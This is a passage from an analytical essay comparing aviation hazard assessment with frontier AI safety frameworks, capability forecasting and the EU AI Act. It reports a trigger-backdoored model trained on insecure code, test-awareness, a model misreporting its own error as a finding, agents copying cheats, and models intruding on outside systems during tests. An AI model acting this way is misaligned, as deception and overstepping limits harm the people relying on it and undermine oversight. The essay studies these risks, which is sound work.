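But the researchers also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the request. A coding agent with web search can look up much of what its training left out. The models were also very small by current standards, and a larger one might work out more of the missing material from related science that the filter let through.

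Hacking would be much harder to filter out of the training data than virology. A document on growing a virus is fairly easy to distinguish from one on sorting a list. But programmers learn to avoid memory errors from the same documents that attackers use to learn to exploit them, and a coding model that had never read about these errors would presumably make more of them. The abilities most closely related to the one a model is trained for are the hardest to remove without damaging it, and for a coding model they include some of the most dangerous.

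Developers therefore mostly leave the ability in place and restrict its use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model. Fable has strong security and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. For Opus 5, Anthropic uses a two-stage filter. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request, and a separate model examines whatever the detector flags and helps determine whether to block it. The filter lets customers look for weaknesses in source code but blocks them from writing exploits.

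This ability is closest to deactivated code among the four kinds of code in NASA's list, and DO-178C would call for evidence that nothing can reactivate it by accident. Anthropic faces a harder task because some of its users will try to reactivate the ability on purpose.

### What it would take to show innocuity

One approach, based on aviation's battery monitor, is to limit the system's possible outputs. An airline could restrict a troubleshooting assistant to approved procedures, but hardly anyone would buy a coding product restricted to approved repairs. People use coding agents to write new programs, and a program can do nearly anything a computer can. Permissions and isolation limit what the agent does while it is working, but not what the customer does with the finished program.

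The alternative is to leave the model's output unrestricted and show that none of it is harmful. A developer would need a complete account of what the model can do, a list of unacceptable effects, and some reason to believe that training, customers and other agents will not later change what the model can do. Nobody has such an account, and the experiments on insecure code and shared files suggest that later changes are also hard to rule out.

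Even extensive testing cannot give a full account of what a model can do. If a developer runs a million varied requests and finds no harmful behaviour, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million requests lead to harm, but only for requests drawn in the same way as the tests. There are 10²⁰⁰ ways to string together 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still outnumber any possible set of tests.

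Conventional avionics software also has far too many possible inputs to test them all. But its engineers have requirements and readable code, which give them grounds to expect that the software will behave at an untested altitude as it does at the tested altitudes on either side. They can't interpolate in the same way from a model's answers about sorting lists to its answer about ruling the world, and before 2025 few people would have expected training on one kind of request to affect the other.

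Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, mainly when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger could have asked thousands of questions and concluded that the model was fine.

Tests also detect mainly what testers have decided to look for. Anthropic measures exploit-writing in such detail because it already worries about exploits. Once the best models can get nearly full marks on a test, it no longer shows how much further the ability goes, which is why Anthropic dropped one security benchmark from the Opus 5 evaluation. Opus 5 also showed elevated awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have undermined its conclusions, but it is one more reason to doubt that behaviour in a test matches behaviour in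 use.

A developer can make a more modest claim, that the model's extra abilities stay below a stated limit for each danger on a list. Anthropic does roughly this. Some of the largest gains in Opus 5 were in agentic coding, but the company also tested whether it could help with chemical and biological weapons, a danger no one would have identified from a list of coding functions. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. It says it is difficult to be fully confident either way about whether a model could significantly help someone with basic training make known ones, so it assumes that Opus 5 could and applies the matching protections.

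## Naming hazards before training from capability forecasts

Anthropic tested Opus 5 after training it, but engineers write an FHA before they have anything to test. To do the same for a frontier model, the developer would list its hazards before the training run. Without a declared function to start from, the developer would have to use a capability forecast, a prediction of what the model will be able to do. Developers already make such forecasts to decide how to spend money on training, and Meta has built them into its safety procedure.

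### What Meta writes down in advance

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, describes how the company handles catastrophic risks from its most capable models. In a stage called "anticipate", staff record each model's expected capabilities, release plan, intended uses and computing needs. They then look for existing models, from Meta or other companies, that are similar in these respects. Meta tests and uses this "reference class" throughout development as a guide to the new model. At least part of this work presumably happens before training, since an estimate of computing needs is only useful then.

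Meta also holds workshops where experts look for "threat scenarios", ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Set against the columns of an FHA, its procedure looks like this:

| In an FHA | Nearest counterpart at Meta | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Anticipated capabilities and intended uses | Staff predict an ability but don't commit to it |
| Phase of flight | Development, internal use, and several kinds of release | Risk can arise before anyone outside uses the model |
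| Failure condition | Threat scenario | The model may be working exactly as intended |
| Effect on the aircraft and people | Catastrophic outcome | Other Meta processes deal with smaller harms |
| Severity class | Risk threshold: moderate or lower, high, critical | Grades the model's contribution to the harm |
| Allowed probability | No number; the test is whether the model could "substantially contribute" | Someone has to judge what is substantial |
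| Development assurance level | Security and safeguards required at each threshold | They depend on test results |
| Service experience | Reference class | The comparable models may be only months old |

The largest difference is that an FHA derives its failure conditions from functions, while Meta derives its threat scenarios from thinking about catastrophes. Meta's staff use expected capabilities to help choose comparable models and tests, so a forecast of better agentic coding wouldn't add a threat scenario by itself. Meta typically tests for cybersecurity risks once a model reaches a certain standard of coding, and staff would mainly use the forecast to predict when that test will happen.

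Most of the twelve failures in the worked table for a coding agent would not qualify for Meta's list, which includes only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and not achievable today without general-purpose AI. An aircraft analyst would find the last condition strange, since an FHA includes brake failure even though older aircraft had it too. That condition makes more sense for a company asking what its model adds to existing dangers.

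Meta's entries on loss of control are close to an FHA. One is losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and another is losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Both describe the loss of a function, but one performed by Meta's staff and their monitoring tools rather than by the model. A developer can define a monitor's purpose exactly even when the model has no defined purpose.

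### What a capability threshold does

A severity class describes how bad an effect would be. Improving the S18's brakes would make their loss less likely, but the loss would still belong to the same class. A capability threshold describes the model, so a developer can cross one by training a better model, even if the estimated severity of an attack hasn't changed.

Crossing a threshold can stop a project. If a Meta model reaches the high threshold, the company may release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. At the critical threshold, the restriction also covers development. In aviation, by contrast, a catastrophic classification sets how rare the condition must be, and designers may continue if they can meet that limit.

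Nobody can divide a limit worded as "substantially contribute" among a filter, a monitor and a training method the way engineers divide a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour among the parts of a system. Even if each of these safeguards blocks most attempts, someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk counts as moderate.

A developer with a capability threshold also has to forecast roughly when a model will cross it, because security and monitoring take time to build. An FHA can assign a severity class to brake failure without predicting when that failure will become catastrophic.

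### When other developers assess their models

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, applies to models during training as well as before and after release. xAI commits to a full assessment at least once a year, with smaller ones at trigger points such as an updated model, a serious incident or a riskier integration into its own systems. It names four standing areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also admits that nobody can easily anticipate everything the public will do with a model.

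OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A "High" rating calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also calls for them during development. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework identifies foreseeable routes to severe harm, then determines the minimum ability a model would need for each. The company sets its alert levels below that minimum so tests give some warning before a model reaches it.

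Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements made after pretraining. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing. The company has since moved to periodic risk reports.

All these companies name some hazards before a training run, because their lists of danger areas already exist. But those lists are much the same for a coding model as for one meant to tutor children. Meta's record of what it expects from each model is closer to the first column of a functional hazard assessment.

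The timing of assessments also depends on how fast models improve. At the rate measured in November, the length of task a model can handle doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year, so xAI will probably need its trigger points more than its annual assessment.

### Forecasting loss

Developers can often accurately forecast a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Before a large run, they train several small models and fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) increases. A common form is L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where L is loss, C is compute, L₀ is the loss that extra compute cannot remove, and a and b are constants estimated from the small runs.

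Suppose trial runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations reach losses of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.92. These invented figures fit a floor of 0.60 plus a remainder that shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute, from 0.50 to 0.40 to 0.32. Two more tenfold increases bring the remainder to about 0.205, so a run of 10²⁵ operations should reach a loss of about 0.805. The three trials together use about 1% as much compute as the large run.

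An analyst can't write a hazard from "0.805", though. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their progress by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says developers may not be testing for them today. His forecast gives analysts a loss level at which to expect new rows, but not the hazards to write in them.

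Davidmanheim also objects that the numbers are hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per fragment.

Loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But much of a coding agent's skill comes later, when developers reward it for completing tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives approximate losses for four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

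| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. A developer that forecast loss perfectly could still have been badly wrong about what these models could do. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together, including how well a model can evade monitoring, which relates much more directly to a hazard than loss does.

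Even the rate at which loss falls can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Extending the earlier trend for nine months from that point would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, whereas the new trend gives 0.117.

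This does not show that scaling laws failed, because a scaling law relates loss to compute for a given training method, while this line relates loss to time. Over time, a company can spend more on compute or find a better method. But a developer planning next year's model has to guess how much it will spend and how much its method will improve.

### Compute as a guide

Kaplan's figures on compute are another reason for caution about capability forecasts. He reports that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the world's most capable models, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research.

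backslashN (2026) writes in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that the count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter notes in reply that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Suppose a developer plans a training run the same size as its last one, with methods that are four times as efficient. A forecaster who counts operations would expect no change, while one who counts effective compute would expect a fourfold increase, enough to trigger a full assessment under Anthropic's 2024 policy. The second approach is better, but only if someone can measure the efficiency of methods that may still be changing.

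The rate of improvement may also change during the forecast period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The developer can therefore make a better forecast than outsiders, who will struggle to check it.

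### Forecasting the length of a task

A more intuitive forecast uses the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Earlier rates were slower. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days, or seven months, over the longer run. The choice of rate makes a large difference over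 nine months:

| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Forecast from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run) | 2.4-fold | 66 hours |
| 185 days (2024) | 2.8-fold | 75 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 4.1-fold | 110 hours |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 5.7-fold | 153 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the lowest forecast is less than two weeks of human work and the highest is nearly four. One of Meta's threat scenarios involves finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. If that meant only 160 hours of work, models would reach it in about 9 months at the faster rate and 18 months at the slower one. It would therefore be an urgent row in one developer's plan and a distant one in another's. (The comparison is crude, since a team-month is more than 160 hours, and some models are much better at hacking than at other long tasks.)

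Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than double the previous best. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and expected more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

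The 27 hours reported in November are closer to Cotra's January forecast than to her correction. This may not mean the January forecast was better, because METR had changed the tasks, and 27 hours on the new ones may represent more ability than 27 hours on the old ones. Going from about 5 to 27 hours in a year would mean doubling roughly every five months. That is slower than METR's own estimate, which also suggests that the two scales don't match. Cotra had warned in March that METR might struggle to make tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year.

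*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error that large equals about four months of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time can thus hide changes in how much difficulty increases with each doubling.

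Real work is messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from a capability index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Converting index scores to hours may account for part of the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that internal work may include tasks nobody could complete. Still, it is difficult to explain such a wide gap entirely by these two factors.

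Both horizons matter for a hazard assessment. An attacker can often break a job into clear steps with results that a computer can check, so the analyst should use the higher horizon to estimate what an attacker could do. Ordinary customers give vague instructions, so the lower horizon is a better guide to how often the agent will fail them. An analyst who used only the higher horizon would probably expect too few accidents.

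### Comparing a new model with earlier ones

Meta's reference class depends on models with similar scores behaving similarly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The best score on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above both the trend and the previous record of 169. At the old rate, that five-point gain would have taken about four months.

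OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on jobs that Epoch's staff do. The work was graded by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

An earlier round would have given little warning of the gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the leading models from the same two companies each scored 65%. They explain that 65% is still a failure because a manager would reject or send back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models. A hazard analyst would care a lot about a confident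 false report like that, but it lowers an average score by only a few points.

The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding, so forecasts for a coding agent may be more reliable than forecasts for a research assistant. Even for coding, a general index can rank models wrongly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

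Comparisons with earlier models are also unreliable when training methods change. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The speedup may be smaller on tasks where answers are hard to check. In early 2024, no earlier model would have been a good basis for predicting what those reasoning models could do.

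### What a developer can still change

An early list is useful despite these errors, because some decisions are easy to make before training and hard or impossible to make afterwards. The developer can filter documents on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, choose which tasks to reward, and isolate the computers on which agents will practise. Tests also take time to prepare. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, which a developer can't easily fit between training a model and releasing it.

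For a coding model due in nine months, part of the list might look like this (an illustration, not any developer's plan):

| Forecast and its basis | Hazard | Decision before training | What would reopen the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes tasks of 66 to 153 human hours half the time, from METR's trend | One misreading spoils weeks' worth of work | Reward the agent for stopping at agreed stages for review | A measured horizon outside the range |
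| Writes working exploits, because earlier coding models did | Intrusion into outside systems during training | Build and test the isolation before any agent gets tools | More exploits than the last model on the same test |
| Learns virology from general text, as earlier models did | Help with a biological weapon | Filter the documents | A score above that of a small model trained on filtered text |

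The last column may be the most useful because it turns a forecast into a stated assumption that a test can contradict. Boeing didn't put its assumption about pilots' reaction times in that form until too late. A wide range is acceptable if the developer plans for the top of it. In the first row, stopping for review is sensible at either 66 or 153 hours, so the analyst doesn't need to know which growth rate is right.

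But each row describes an ability that someone had already thought of, so an ability that no one forecast gets no named hazard, test or safeguard. The forecasting methods can suggest that exploit writing will improve, and perhaps by how much, because testers have measured it in earlier models. The same methods would not have suggested a row for the side effects of training on insecure code.

### Adding rows during training

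A defender of early analysis can reply that the list of hazards doesn't have to be final. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and can test each one and add any hazards they find. Aircraft makers revise an FHA similarly. Meta monitors performance against its reference class throughout development and treats surprising results as a reason for further tests. xAI also assesses checkpoints.

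This reply works well for abilities that emerge gradually and affect people only after release. If a checkpoint writes twice as many exploits as expected, the developer can strengthen the filters before any customer gets access.

But the timing of the checkpoints matters. The Sonnet models with nearly equal loss differed by up to 10 points on the capability index, so a developer that tested only at the end of pretraining would have missed a lot. The developer also needs checkpoints during reinforcement learning, when the agent may already be running commands and could take a harmful action before the test that would have led someone to expect it. Isolation during that phase has to be strong enough for abilities that are not yet on the list.

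Rows added late to the hazard table also have less influence. If a checkpoint nine-tenths of the way through pretraining shows detailed knowledge of pathogens, the developer can restrict access or train the model to refuse, but filtering the documents would mean restarting pretraining. The money already spent gives managers a reason to judge the new row leniently. They could reduce that pressure by deciding in advance which results would delay a release and who has the authority to delay it.

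The value of a revision also depends on which questions people reopen. After Boeing strengthened MCAS, its engineers looked at the ratings again and kept them. Meta presumes that a model keeps its original risk threshold after minor modifications, including added tools and further training that increases a dangerous capability. It requires a new report only for changes it considers significant, which probably saves a lot of unnecessary work. But someone has to recognise that a change is significant, and strengthening MCAS took only a small change to the software.

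Under Meta's rules, a model can reach the critical threshold if it introduces a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity the company cannot characterise or limit. Treating an unknown risk as severe until someone understands it is more cautious than leaving it off the list, but staff have to notice it first. Meta acknowledges that it cannot anticipate every threat scenario, and one scenario it lists is that new abilities emerge faster than it can evaluate them. If the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow nearly sixfold while a team spends nine months preparing tests for today's models.

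## The EU AI Act's separate treatment of systems and general-purpose models

Meta and xAI decided for themselves which dangers to look for, but in the European Union, the AI Act makes part of this work a legal duty. The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has one set of rules for AI systems, the products people use, and another for the general-purpose models inside many of them. The duties of a system's provider depend largely on the system's intended purpose, while those of a general-purpose model's developer depend mainly on what the model can do, so the model doesn't need an intended purpose.

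### A purpose that the provider declares

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider's advertising, instructions and technical documents all count as evidence of the purpose, so a company can't sell a program as a diagnostic tool and disclaim that use in the manual.

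Intended purpose plays much the same role in the Act as intended function does in aviation. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so nobody can judge performance without knowing what the system is for. Applying the FAA's definition of failure also requires knowing what the system is for.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Its purpose may be on a list in Annex III of the Act, which includes choosing job applicants and marking exams. Or it may be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside assessment. (It can also be such a product itself.)

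Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the known and foreseeable risks of using it as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from people's predictable behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This is the part of the Act closest to an FHA, because the analyst starts from a declared use and asks what could go wrong. It is broader than an FHA in that foreseeable misuse can presumably include some deliberate acts. The definition mentions other AI systems, so it might also cover an agent that copies a cheat from another agent. But the Act has no severity classes or numerical limits, and the provider has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

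The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation, with no bearing on safety, do not count as safety components. However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its provider calls it. A provider therefore has to trace the effects of a failure before relying on the exclusion, much as an FHA analyst would. Collins's altitude adviser looks like performance optimisation, and its minor rating would support leaving it out. (Aviation has its own arrangement, in which regulators take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules.)

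The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so no provider has to comply with Article 9 yet.

### Models that the law defines by ability

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its developer markets it. Calling a broad model a coding model therefore doesn't change its category. A frontier model trained for agentic coding that can also explain virology would presumably qualify.

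The provider of a general-purpose model generally has to document it and give information to the companies that build on it. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from these two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55, including evaluating their models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents.

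The Act defines systemic risk fairly narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model.

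Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The July amendments did not change this threshold, although the Commission has a separate power to do so. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since a provider can estimate the operations in a planned run, this duty can arise before training starts.

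The threshold is measured in operations rather than effective compute, so a developer with better methods could stay below it and still match a model above it. The European Commission could still designate the developer's model as one with systemic risk. In its answers to questions about agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that designation, so a coding model might qualify.

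### How the Code of Practice has developers look for risks

A developer whose model took 10²⁵ operations to train must look for systemic risks, but that figure doesn't show what the risks are. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice sets out a way to find them. It applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

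Signatories must always assess four specified risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Signatories then search for other risks. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, they do this by compiling a list from broad types of harm, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. ALLAI's examples include major accidents and damage to democratic processes.

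Signatories also consider where a risk could come from, including the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and access that people give it. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios for how the model could lead to the harm. They test the model, estimate how probable and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the risk again.

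Suppose a developer applies this to an agentic coding model. The developer starts with offensive hacking, because the Code names it, and might consider a scenario in which criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals at once. The criminals would need a model that can find weaknesses, write exploits and carry out a long attack without much help, so the developer tests for those abilities. An FHA analyst would work in the opposite direction, starting with the function "run commands" and then identifying the damage that a wrong command could do.

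The search for other risks can start from the model instead. A developer that sees its agents refusing to give up on impossible tasks could ask what harm this tendency might cause at scale. This is closer to an FHA, but someone must first notice the tendency. The later steps also resemble an FHA, since a scenario describes an effect on people, as a failure condition does, and the developer estimates severity and probability. But the developer then compares the results with tiers that it defines mainly by capability, and these tiers work more like Meta's thresholds than aviation's severity classes.

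As with Meta's list, most rows of the worked table for a coding agent would not appear in such an assessment. An agent that deletes one customer's database does serious but not systemic damage. The same mistake would probably have to affect a great many customers to count as systemic.

Signatories must do the full assessment at least before release, with lighter evaluations at earlier trigger points, which they can define by training compute or stage of development. ALLAI describes a large training run as another occasion for the full assessment. On that reading, a developer would list risks before training, as in an FHA, but a signatory that did only the minimum could leave most of the search for risks until the model existed. The chapter does require one kind of capability forecast, an estimate of when a signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has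 reached. This helps signatories prepare for risks already on their list, but it doesn't add new ones.

### One model, three companies

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A second company builds the model into a coding assistant and sells it for writing and reviewing software. A bank buys the assistant and uses it to score job applicants' programming tests.

| Stage | Who is responsible | What they must assess | In force |
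|---|---|---|---|
| General model on the market | Developer | Systemic risks | Yes; the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026 |
| Coding assistant | Software company | Whether the assistant's purpose makes it high-risk | High-risk rules from 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring job applicants | Bank, as the new provider | Risks of the new purpose and of foreseeable misuse | From 2 December 2027 |

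Annex III does not list coding among its uses. If the assistant is not a safety component either, the Act does not require the software company to carry out anything like an FHA of it, though the company still has some transparency duties towards users. A national authority usually supervises an assistant built by a separate company. If the model's developer had built the assistant itself, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise both the model and the assistant.

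The bank takes on much more responsibility because, under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's purpose and so makes it high-risk becomes its provider. CEE Legal Matters, a legal magazine, gives the example of someone at a company using Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs, which Microsoft has forbidden. A lawyer it quotes calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because a company could become a provider without realising it. The bank would have to assess software it did not build, containing a model it probably can't inspect.

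The July amendments should help, because they require the software company to cooperate with the bank, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. A supplier of shared avionics computers does roughly the same for the company that installs them. But these duties don't apply if the software company has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, so the bank could lose its best source of information because of one sentence in the terms of sale. The bank would still need a written agreement on information and access with whoever supplies the model, and publishing the weights under an open-source licence does not exempt the model's developer.

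The most dangerous use in the earlier example might not count as a high-risk use of AI under the AI Act. If the maker of an infusion pump has the assistant write the pump's software, the assistant does not become part of the pump. Medical device law covers the finished software, but the Act would probably not require anyone to assess how the assistant could fail while writing it.

Neither set of rules in the AI Act requires the two companies to look for the hazard posed by the man who asks for a program to spy on his wife. The assistant isn't high-risk, so nobody has to analyse its foreseeable misuse under Article 9, and harm to one household is far too small to count as a systemic risk. Other laws may still punish him.

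Lawmakers have closed that gap for one kind of abuse. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the system's capabilities or design make it a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The second condition is close to innocuity because it covers harmful output that nobody declared as a function, but lawmakers could write it only because they already knew about the harm.

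### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its developer releases it or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

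In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that OpenAI's case probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. He points out that aviation has independent accident investigators who cover test flights as well as certified operations.

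There are also good arguments that the law covers what providers do before releasing a model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that under the Code, providers manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. According to LexisNexis, the Commission has also recognised that some duties of model providers relate to the development stage. It is hard to see how providers could meet these duties if the law covered nothing they did before release.

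Pistillo also argues that a developer can bring a model within the Act by using it internally, unless the developer created and uses the model solely for scientific research, though he describes the question as open. This argument might not cover the incidents, because "putting into service" means supplying a system for use in the EU "for its intended purpose", and a security test in an American laboratory may not fit that definition.

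The Commission has acted as though the existing law is sufficient. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers on security, safety and copyright. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Later that month, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. In its requests to developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

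As of early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported that it could do so in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, for which the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

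One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as applying only to released models, but covering their development as well. A developer that put a model on the market after careless testing would then be in breach. But a developer that abandoned a model after an accident in testing might not be, even if releasing the model would have put it in breach. If any of the tested models was already on the market, the exemption would be harder to invoke, because it covers only activity before release.

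## Hazard analyses that do not start from functions

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers begin with a harm and work back to the model. Safety engineers already had a more detailed method of this kind, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Leveson and her colleague Thomas. Analysts using STPA start from what people could lose, so they can begin without a list of functions. That would help with a frontier model, unless they need the list later in the analysis.

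### From a loss to its causes

STPA assumes that accidents can happen when nothing has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft whose software stopped pilots from using the thrust reversers in the air. The software detected landings partly from the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. On a very wet runway the wheels hydroplaned, so the software did not detect the landing and kept the reversers disabled. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, although every part had worked as designed.

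Analysts begin by listing losses, which can involve anything the people affected value. They then look for hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. A hazard has to be something the designers can influence, so the analysts must decide where the system ends.

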